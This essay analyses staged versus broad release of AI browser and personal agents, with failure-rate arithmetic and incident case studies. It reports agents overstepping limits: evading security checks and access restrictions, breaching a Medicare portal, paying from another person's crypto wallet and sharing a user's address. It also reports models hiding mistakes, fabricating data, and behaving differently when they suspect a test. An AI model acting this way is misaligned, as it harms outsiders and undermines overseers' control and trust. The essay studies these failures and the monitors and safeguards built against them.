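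Techlicious reports that Anthropic reviewed both of Manifold's findings within a day and closed them. The company said it already had an internal report of the fake-click problem and that nobody outside its own systems could reach the other flaw, though independent researchers dispute the claim about reachability. The attack needs a malicious extension already in the user's browser, so it is harder than planting text on a web page. These reports predate general availability and don't show whether Anthropic fixed the flaws by then. Seven weeks after Manifold's check, Anthropic announced general availability with automatic approval. That kind of setting had raised the severity score, although the new classifier might block some of the resulting actions.

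### What happened to users

Researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do with these flaws, but that isn't evidence that anyone has exploited them. In its announcements of the pilot, the November beta and general availability, Anthropic didn't report how many users encountered a real attack, how many attacks succeeded or how they harmed the victims. The company collects some of this information, since it lists real-world monitoring as a source for its attack library.

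Without such figures, even a large fall in the attack success rate doesn't show that fewer people were harmed. The extension's audience grew from 1,000 people to every paying subscriber who wanted it, and Claude now handles longer tasks with fewer interruptions. If a hundred times as many people use an agent and each encounters attacks as often as before, the success rate has to fall a hundredfold to keep the number of victims the same. The tests also leave out Claude's own mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, and Anthropic didn't report a rate for those in any of the three announcements.

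Anthropic's advice to users has changed little. In August 2025, it told pilot testers to avoid sites involving financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. In its current safety guide, it still strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle contracts or process health information, and adds work accounts with sensitive company data to the list. Yet when it announced general availability, Anthropic recommended the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, where sensitive company data is hard to avoid.

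## What can a small preview fail to show?

Anthropic opened its Claude for Chrome pilot to 1,000 subscribers because its own tests couldn't reproduce real browsing. A thousand people will do things with an agent that no tester thought of, but they won't use it enough to expose rare failures, and they may differ from the millions who get it later. The agent can also harm people who aren't in the preview.

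### How likely a rare failure is to appear

Suppose 1,000 preview users each give an agent 20 tasks a day for 30 days, which makes 600,000 tasks. Suppose also that once in a million tasks the agent does something serious, such as sending a tax return to the wrong person. If the tasks are independent, the chance of this happening at least once during the preview is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{600{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.6} \approx 0.45$$

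The failure will therefore probably never occur during the preview. If the company then releases the same agent to ten million people who use it equally often, they will give it 200 million tasks a day, and the failure will occur about 200 times a day.

| How often the agent fails | Chance of at least one failure in the preview | Failures per day with ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tasks | Almost 100% | 20,000 |
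| Once in 100,000 tasks | 99.8% | 2,000 |
| Once in a million tasks | 45% | 200 |
| Once in 10 million tasks | 6% | 20 |
| Once in 100 million tasks | 0.6% | 2 |

A preview of this size is good at finding failures that happen at least once in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, even a preview with no serious failures would be compatible with a rate of one in 200,000, or 1,000 failures a day after the wider release. That rate might be acceptable if the agent were ordering the wrong carton of milk, but not if it were emptying people's mailboxes.

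Twenty tasks a day is also a generous assumption. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Plus subscribers got 40 messages a month. If each message started one task, 1,000 subscribers would complete 40,000 tasks a month, and the chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure in that month would be about 4%.

The company can learn from a failure during the preview only if somebody notices and reports it. If it hears about one serious failure in ten, its chance of hearing about this failure falls from 45% to about 6%. Even if it does receive a report, it can't tell much from a single one about how common the problem is. One failure in 600,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 24 million to one in 108,000. With ten million users, that range runs from 8 failures a day to almost 1,900.

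The company could run the preview for longer or admit more people. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure, it needs about three million tasks, which would take 1,000 users five months or 10,000 users 15 days.

Running a preview longer won't reveal a failure that depends on something none of its users have. Suppose the agent makes a mistake only in a payroll program that one person in a thousand uses. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 preview users has that program, and then the preview could run for years without revealing the mistake.

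### Early users and later users

Preview users are rarely a random sample of the people who will get the agent later. Operator's first users lived in the United States and paid $200 a month. Claude for Chrome went first to Max subscribers who had volunteered. Anthropic blocked financial sites and advised users to avoid legal and medical ones.

These precautions protected the testers, but they also limited the pilot's evidence about the sites where mistakes do the most harm. Testers could see how Claude behaved in shops and inboxes, but that was weak evidence of how it would behave in a brokerage account, which it can now open if the user agrees. Some testers presumably ignored the advice, but their results may not generalize because most users don't ignore safety advice.

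A preview run in only one country can also miss errors that appear in others. In the United States 03/04 means March 4, while in most of Europe it means April 3. An agent that always read dates the American way could book hotels correctly throughout an American preview and then get European bookings wrong.

It is hard to predict whether early users will make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. Enthusiasts may recognise a suspicious request that a newcomer would approve. But they may set harder tasks and give the agent more freedom, as experienced Claude Code users did by approving actions automatically. Adding more enthusiasts won't correct either bias. A company could recruit some preview users for their inexperience, languages or software, but the order in which subscription plans get access mostly reflects what people pay.

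### Why attackers may wait

An attacker who hides instructions on a public web page can harm only those visitors whose agents read it. The expected number of victims is roughly

$$\text{victims} = V \times s \times p$$

where $V$ is the number of visits to the page, $s$ is the share of visits made by the agent, and $p$ is the attack success rate. Suppose the page gets a million visits. During a small preview the agent might account for one visit in 100,000, which makes ten. At the 11.2% success rate that Anthropic measured at the start of its pilot, the attacker can expect about one victim. If the agent later becomes so popular that it makes one visit in ten, the same page would produce about 300 victims, even at a success rate of 0.3%.

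The traffic figures are invented, and ordinary attacks probably succeed less often than the strong ones in Anthropic's tests. But an attack takes about as much work to write for a small preview as for a popular product, so a criminal who would ignore the preview might consider the product worth a month's effort. A company that sees almost no attacks during a preview can't easily tell whether the agent is hard to fool or few people have tried.

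A small preview can still attract some attacks. Security researchers attack new agents early, because being first brings them attention, and they usually report what they find. A criminal might also target one preview user with valuable accounts. Attacks written for one agent may also work on another. Chen and colleagues found thousands of real injections on pages that a deployed agent had read, so an agent that enters a preview now will probably encounter some attacks meant for its competitors. Recent previews are therefore somewhat more informative than those of early 2025, but they still can't show the attacks that criminals will write once the new agent is popular.

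### When the product changes after the preview

A preview teaches a company about a particular model with particular permissions. If the company then changes either, it can't simply combine the results of tasks from before and after the change. For example, OpenAI changed the models behind Dots before Plus subscribers got access, and Anthropic has replaced many of the approval requests in Claude in Chrome with a classifier.

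A change in permissions can expose a mistake the agent was already making. Suppose an agent tries to order the wrong item in one purchase out of 1,000, and users reject nine out of ten of these orders when the agent asks for confirmation. Preview users will receive one wrong item in 10,000 purchases. If the company later replaces the confirmation request with an automatic check that catches only half of the wrong orders, customers will receive one wrong item in 2,000 purchases, five times as many as before, even though the model has not changed.

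The company could predict this if it counted rejected orders as well as completed ones. It could also run the new version on recorded tasks from the preview and compare the results. But recorded tasks can't show how users will behave once the agent stops asking them questions. For example, users may give it longer jobs and watch it less closely.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes in detail a case in which limited use revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. The case involved an internal, general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before the paper came out, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. In OpenAI's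 examples, the model works through code and commands more than through a mouse, but the difficulties apply to any agent that works for hours without supervision.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI ran it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions asked participants to submit results to a public GitHub page. After about an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted its work to the GitHub page.

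OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. One of these entries came from Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest. The entry credited OpenAI's model. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. The case also resembles a prompt injection without an attacker, since OpenAI's model followed instructions in material it had read instead of its user's instructions.

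In another case, the model was working on a problem and found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. When a security check blocked its first attempt to retrieve them, the model deliberately evaded the check and openly described doing so in its comments to the user. Each step might have looked acceptable on its own. A safeguard that checks only whether the next action is allowed can therefore allow every step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole.

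OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new evaluations, or tests of model behaviour, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in actual use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them for longer. A new monitor reviews the whole history of a task for signs that the model is evading a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Users also got better ways to inspect what the model had done.

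To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access, and by July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI gave no detection rate for this test, and its judgement of severity is open to question. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model explored other machines for no good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. Both are worrying signs in an agent that might one day have access to a company's payroll, even if a user might forgive them.

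Staged release exposed behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and it was serious enough that the company withdrew the model. Because only a limited group inside OpenAI had access, the withdrawal didn't disrupt any customer's work, and the company had time to fix what it found. If OpenAI had relied on its existing evaluations and gone straight to a public release, the same behaviour would have appeared on customers' machines.

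But OpenAI's explanation that limited deployment let it find the gaps in time is a little too favourable. The model submitted its work to GitHub during an internal evaluation, so a test had effects outside the company. And several weeks without incident among a limited group of staff can't rule out rare failures, for the same reason that an uneventful preview can't.

### The breach of a Medicare portal

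One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website a month before the company published its account of the pause, and OpenAI didn't know about it when it published. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time (still June 18 in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and had created a small test file on the server.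 The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the access took place during internal training and evaluation, so the agent was not in a preview or any other stage of release. Training and evaluation come even before a company's staff try an agent on their own work. Information Age adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

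Like the Hugging Face incident, the breach shows that keeping an agent away from customers doesn't keep it away from everyone else, but it isn't evidence that previews fail. Unless the company also restricts what the agent can reach, it can affect people who have never heard of it and who have no warning screen to read or button to stop it.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. It had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, it emailed Services Australia's public address for security tips. Staff read the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after the email arrived, so the government was responsible for some of the delay.

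According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there had been no broader compromise of Australia's network but called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

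The first eight weeks of the delay were a failure of monitoring, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. OpenAI then chose to wait another four weeks, while the portal still had a weakness that its owner didn't know about. Reporting early would have been useful even without a full explanation, because the agency could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI continued its investigation.

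Late feedback also affects decisions about release. A company that reviewed its agents' record in July, before deciding whether to give more people access, would have found nothing about the portal. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to the first outside organisations on September 3, the company knew about the breach but the Australian government and the public didn't, so outsiders who judged OpenAI's record that day were missing an important part of it.

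### What OpenAI's other disclosures add

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents that OpenAI discovered late. On September 16, it published six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour during training or evaluation, and promised to disclose such incidents more systematically. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the behaviour included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data.

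A month later, the total had reached 19. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June but that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical, but it continued. In another, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

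An automated grader, a model that scores other models' work, also did not consistently flag the hospital download. If a grader fails to flag a break-in and rewards the result, the developer may train the next model to break in.

Nineteen incidents among billions of runs is a tiny proportion, though OpenAI may have missed others. If such an incident happened ten times in a billion tasks, a preview of 600,000 tasks would have a 0.6% chance of containing one. Internal agents often run with fewer safeguards, so the rates in a public product should differ. Even so, a developer that runs billions of tasks internally may encounter its agents' rarest failures long before any preview, if it checks the records promptly.

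Forlini reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all evaluation runs and all reinforcement learning training. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem. Agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

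Cutting agents off from the internet is a sensible way to protect outsiders, but it makes tests less realistic. An agent that has practised only on copies of websites may first use a real government portal when a customer asks it to look something up. Developers then depend more on a preview to learn how the agent behaves on the live web, so the preview needs good monitoring from the first day.

### Models that suspect a test

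A model may also recognise an unrealistic test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder, OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Inconsistent data or an implausible reply from a simulated tool can reveal the test. The model may then behave as the testers would like during the test, but differently in ordinary use.

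In an extreme case, a model might misbehave 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, its measured failure rate will be only 1%. Real models are unlikely to be so consistent, but a developer who doesn't know how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour can't correct for the effect.

Tests could also understate how often attacks succeed, because an agent that thinks a web page is a mock-up may be warier of the instructions on it than it would be on a real shop's site. A preview is less prone to this problem because the shops, emails and users are real.

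## Is it better to release in stages or to everyone at once?

Releasing in stages is probably better for an agent that can spend money and read private messages, mainly because repairs take days or weeks, and after a full release many people would keep using the agent in the meantime. A company might learn more by releasing to everyone at once, as several developers have come close to doing, because a small preview leaves rare failures undiscovered. Stages help only if the company finishes its repairs before it widens access, and they do little for people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

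### Comet, Atlas and OpenClaw

| Agent | Who could use it first | How access changed |
|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | July 2025: subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan, and people invited from a waiting list | October 2025: free for everyone |
| Atlas (OpenAI) | October 2025: Mac users on any ChatGPT plan, but agent mode only for paying subscribers | August 2026: OpenAI retired the browser |
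| OpenClaw (open source) | November 2025: anyone able to install it | No stages |
| Muse (Meta) | September 2026: adults in the United States, with a free plan | Canada within weeks; Japan in October 2026 |

Comet began as a staged release, which at first limited how many people were at risk. Brave reported the flaw that could expose a user's account about two weeks after the launch, while most people still couldn't get the browser. It isn't clear whether Perplexity had finished fixing the flaw by the time it made Comet free. Brave published its screenshot attacks a few weeks after Comet became free, when anyone who had downloaded the browser was a possible victim.

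OpenAI released its Atlas browser broadly and the agent inside it more narrowly. Users could run the agent in a logged-out mode, which kept it away from their accounts, and it was supposed to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. Nolan reports that after the launch, several researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. In December, OpenAI sent a retrained agent to every Atlas user.

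OpenClaw is a free agent that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model. Its maintainers can publish a repair, but they can't install it on anyone's machine or switch off copies already in use. If a user connects OpenClaw to a model on a company's servers, that company can cut the user off, but the user can switch to another model. The maintainers also couldn't choose a cautious first group, because anyone who could follow the installation instructions could have the agent. Technically skilled users can still have accidents. Summer Yue, a Meta employee, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted data of hers after she gave it access to her email (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

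### How Meta released Muse

Muse is the closest of the four to a hosted agent for everyone. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) dates the launch to September 8. Meta meant the free plan to be enough for most people and sold larger allowances for $20 and $100 a month. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

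Fewer people used Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, some weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. That is still about 3,000 times the size of the first group for Claude for Chrome.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes substantial safeguards. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which also holds the user's data. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. When Muse buys something, a one-time card number hides the user's real card from the shop. A separate agent called Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet, and can allow it, block it or ask the user. This separate check makes the design stronger in one respect than Operator's, which asked for confirmation only if the model itself recognised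 that it should.

Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers had found several ways for an agent to break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. The company began urgent repairs on August 27, twelve days before the agent's public launch. The repairs took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so they probably continued after the launch.

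A source at Meta told Koebler that teams had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch. This is one anonymous person's view, and Koebler notes that a late security push isn't unusual before a major release. Still, if Meta had started with 10,000 users, it could have finished the protections with far less personal data at risk.

Later in September, an outside researcher found a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, including its emails and files. Meta initially gave the flaw the third-highest of its five severity levels and began adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). A warning may make users more careful about what they connect, but it doesn't fix the flaw.

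The best-known incident did not involve an attacker. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, says that Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there, Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The family waited for 20 minutes.

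Robb had entered his address as the pickup location but said he had not given Muse permission to share it. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. The confirmation rules may not have covered a chat message to a buyer, since Meta's examples of sensitive actions were sending an email and making a purchase.

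In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees complained about Muse. One had been chatting with it about fishing weather when it brought up two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the balances belonged to someone else. Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026) reports that another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

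Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse was leaking other people's data or making it up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team thought the second was more likely. Muse has built-in prompts to contact users between sessions, and it appeared to make up messages in response. Meta called the cases isolated and said many were made-up messages of this kind, which it had fixed.

Meta also pointed out that employees use versions of Muse that the public doesn't have (Сизов, 2026, *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані*). This is a fair defence of some of the incidents, since companies test unfinished software on their own staff to find faults. It probably doesn't cover the employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Reuters reproduced Muse's access to Signal messages with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute,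 who presumably had the public version. On Android, Muse could read the messages as they appeared in notifications, and a Meta employee found that it had this permission by default.

### What these cases say about release strategy

Muse has the most known incidents among the broad releases, but that is weak evidence that its release strategy caused them. The agents differ in their models, users and purposes. Muse also had millions of users and heavy press attention, so people would have heard about more of its failures even if it failed no more often than the others.

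Outsiders can't correct for this by calculating incidents per task, because the companies don't publish the number of incidents or tasks. The AI Agent Index entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent lists no known incidents, which means only that the compilers found none. According to the same entry, OpenAI didn't disclose the datasets behind its cybersecurity tests.

A company could get much better evidence by choosing at random who on a waiting list gets the agent in September and who gets it in December, after three months of fixes. It could then compare how often each group suffers an unauthorised purchase in its first month. Because the groups are alike, a lower rate in the December group would be good evidence that the agent had become safer for that kind of user, unless attackers or websites had also changed.

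The lottery still wouldn't show whether a broad release in September would have exposed the same faults sooner. To test that directly, researchers would have to randomly assign release strategies to many similar products, which no company is likely to allow. Much of the case for either strategy therefore rests on reasoning about how failures are discovered and how long they take to fix.

### The case for stages

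Suppose an agent has a fault that harms any given user with probability $h$ on any given day. Each victim reports it with probability $q$, and the company needs $T$ days after the first report to repair it. With $N$ users, the expected number of victims is roughly

$$\text{victims} \approx \frac{1}{q} + N h T$$

The first term is the average number of people the agent harms up to and including the first one who reports it. This number doesn't depend on the size of the audience. If one victim in ten reports the fault, the agent harms about ten people before the company hears of it, whether the agent has a thousand users or ten million. With a larger audience, the first report only comes sooner. The second term, the harm during the repair, does grow with the audience.

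For example, suppose the fault harms one user in 100,000 each day and takes 19 days to repair, the time it took before Brave's first attack on Comet seemed to stop working.

| Users | Average wait for the first report | Victims up to the first report | Further victims during the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 days | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 10 days | 10 | 19 |
| 10 million | 2.4 hours | 10 | 1,900 |

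The release to ten million people is by far the most harmful, but the smallest release would take 1,000 days to reveal the fault. No company runs a preview that long, so it would probably widen access without knowing about the fault. A release to 100,000 people reveals the fault in ten days, with about 29 victims. This is a good argument for several steps of increasing size, with enough time at each one for reports to arrive. It gives little support to going from a preview with a thousand users straight to everybody.

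The result also depends heavily on how quickly the company can stop the agent. If it switched the agent off at the first report, $T$ would be close to zero, and the broad release would find the fault within hours without harming more people. In practice, a company with ten million users would hesitate to do that because of one complaint, and might not recognise the complaint among thousands of others. Switching the agent off would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

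Meta found it easier to withdraw something that few people had. TechSpot reports that the company tried using human contractors for some of Muse's phone calls, then rolled back the experiment after employees raised privacy concerns. However, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who said that even after users withdraw an agent's access to their accounts, there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen.

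The calculation so far applies only when the agent harms people one at a time, but a break-in can harm everybody at once. If an attacker had escaped from a Muse virtual machine and reached other users' machines, the number of victims before the first report could have grown with the number of accounts. A small first group limits the damage from that kind of flaw even if nobody notices it for months. This is the strongest reason for Meta to have begun with fewer people, since its engineers already knew that such escapes were possible.

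### The case for breadth

A broad release reaches people and devices that a preview may not include. Muse, for example, read Signal messages through notifications on an Android phone and through accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac, but the same requests failed on an iPhone. Even a long preview for iPhone owners would have missed the problem.

When more people use an agent, they also encounter more attackers. OpenAI says it can look for attacks across its products worldwide, feed the techniques it finds to its automated attacker and use the results to strengthen its defences. This works better with a large audience than with a thousand volunteers.

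However, a small group of users can find many faults. Within three days of OpenAI opening Operator to Pro subscribers, the policy researcher Miles Brundage shared a screenshot of its monitor stopping a harmless task. A user had asked for a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request", and the monitor treated the caption as a possible attack. A wide release helps most with finding rare failures and problems in unusual setups, which suggests widening access after a smaller group has found the obvious faults.

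Delay also deprives people of the agent's benefits. If an agent saves each user an hour a week, withholding it from ten million people for three months loses them about 130 million hours. The one-hour figure is hypothetical, and some users will spend that time correcting the agent's mistakes. But a company that considers only the harm it avoids by waiting will wait too long, particularly if the agent helps people who have difficulty using a mouse or keyboard.

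A broad release can also make access more equal. Meta's free plan removed the price barrier that had limited Operator, but most of the world still couldn't use Muse. Japan became Muse's first market outside North America on October 23, according to AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026). Meta also introduced some features gradually. *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes Muse's phone calls as a beta that Meta was expanding a week after the launch. So even Muse was released in stages, by country and by feature, though very quickly.

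Equal access also spreads the risk to people who can least afford it. An unwanted, non-refundable Airbnb booking is annoying for someone who spends $200 a month on an AI subscription, but it could leave someone with few savings unable to pay the rent. A free plan therefore needs stricter spending limits, or a promise that the company will cover losses its agent causes. Meta made a start by including purchase protection from the payment service Link, which covers damaged or lost items and returns on eligible purchases. Its announcement didn't list unauthorised purchases as covered.

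The last advantage of a broad release is that it gives websites a reason to prepare. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, and Amazon has blocked Muse. A website has little reason to write a policy for an agent that accounts for one visit in 100,000. But developers can warn websites without releasing an agent to millions of people. ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request it sends, so a website can recognise it and decide what to allow. A developer could publish a method like this before a preview begins. This would answer Amazon's complaint that Muse failed to identify itself, though Amazon may also have commercial reasons for keeping agents out.

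### Users as test subjects

Robb told Sataua that he went into his experiment with Muse "like a guinea pig". Some people object that companies shouldn't charge customers to test a product, since companies in other industries pay their testers. The usual reply is that preview users know the product is unfinished and can decline to use it.

That reply depends on what the company has told them, because people can't decline a risk they don't know about. Anthropic published its attack success rate when it invited volunteers for its pilot, so anyone who read it before joining made a reasonably informed choice. In its launch announcement, Meta called Muse safe, secure and private but gave no attack success rate. The employee who received the Signal reminder said she didn't recall anyone asking whether Muse could have access to other apps.

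By this standard, developers treat users better in a preview than in a broad release, even though preview users may pay more, because preview users know they are helping to test something. People who download an app that looks finished are also testing it, but with less warning.

### People who never agreed

Warnings to users don't help the people those users deal with. Usman told the Guardian he had thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. The sister who wrote on Signal had chosen an encrypted app, but encryption can't protect a message from software that reads the recipient's screen.

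Releasing in stages reduces the number of non-users whose messages the agent can read, but those people still haven't consented. If each of 1,000 preview users has exchanged email with 200 people, the agent may be able to read messages from as many as 200,000 people.

One answer is that people have never had much control over who reads the messages they send. An executive's assistant reads the executive's mail, and anyone who receives a letter can show it to a friend. This seems right for an agent that only reads, as long as the developer doesn't keep the messages or train on them. It is much less convincing for an agent that writes back, because people who deal with a human assistant normally know it and can ask to speak to the person in charge.

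A rule that agents must identify themselves would fix much of this with little downside. If Muse had told Usman that it was an AI agent acting for Robb, he could have asked for confirmation from Robb himself before bringing his family across town. A rule against giving out a home address without the user's approval would have prevented the visit. Both rules are useful however many people have the agent, and a company could test them on its own staff before the agent messages anyone outside.

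### Choosing the first users by price

A high price is a poor way to choose testers because it selects people who can afford the subscription, and being able to afford it has little to do with whether they will notice or report mistakes. Forlini quotes OpenAI describing Pro subscribers as its "power user audience", which is a reason to expect detailed feedback from them, but not typical use.

Price often reflects computing cost, as it did with Dots. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave the same reason for Muse's paid plans, but Meta offered a free plan from the first day. A company therefore has to decide who will pay for computing, but it doesn't have to charge its first users.

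A developer that wanted a more representative group could give some places away. At Operator's price of $200 a month, three months of free access for 1,000 people is worth $600,000. Even if heavy use cost several times that, it would be a small expense for OpenAI, which expects to burn through $45 billion this year, according to a report that Forlini cites. The company could keep the group small and choose its members by lottery from volunteers with different incomes.

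### When rivals move faster

The hardest objection to staged release is that it may not protect anyone. Some people who have to wait will use a rival's agent instead, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

Whether this makes waiting counterproductive depends on how many people switch and how much worse the rival is. Let $h_1$ be the rate at which the cautious developer's agent would harm its users if released now, $h_2$ the rate for the rival's agent, and $s$ the share of waiting users who switch. Waiting reduces the total harm as long as

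$$s < \frac{h_1}{h_2}$$

If the rival's agent is four times as dangerous, waiting reduces harm only when fewer than a quarter of the users switch. If the two agents are equally dangerous, waiting reduces harm unless everyone switches. So a company that uses this argument to justify releasing early has to show that its rival's agent is much more dangerous and that many of its own users would switch.

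No public evidence shows whether releasing Dots in stages lost OpenAI customers to Muse, or whether it reduced harm to users. For two months Dots required a $100 plan, while Muse was free and attracted ten million users. Most of those users had probably never considered paying $100 a month for an agent, so their choice is little evidence of what OpenAI's customers would have done. Neither company has published how often its agent harms users.

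Developers may still face real pressure, because a company can permanently lose customers while it waits. The objection is strongest when a cautious developer acts alone. If every hosted agent had to meet the same safety threshold before a wide release, fewer of the alternatives would be riskier. OpenClaw would remain available regardless, but it takes enough effort to install and maintain that most people who want help with their groceries would probably wait.
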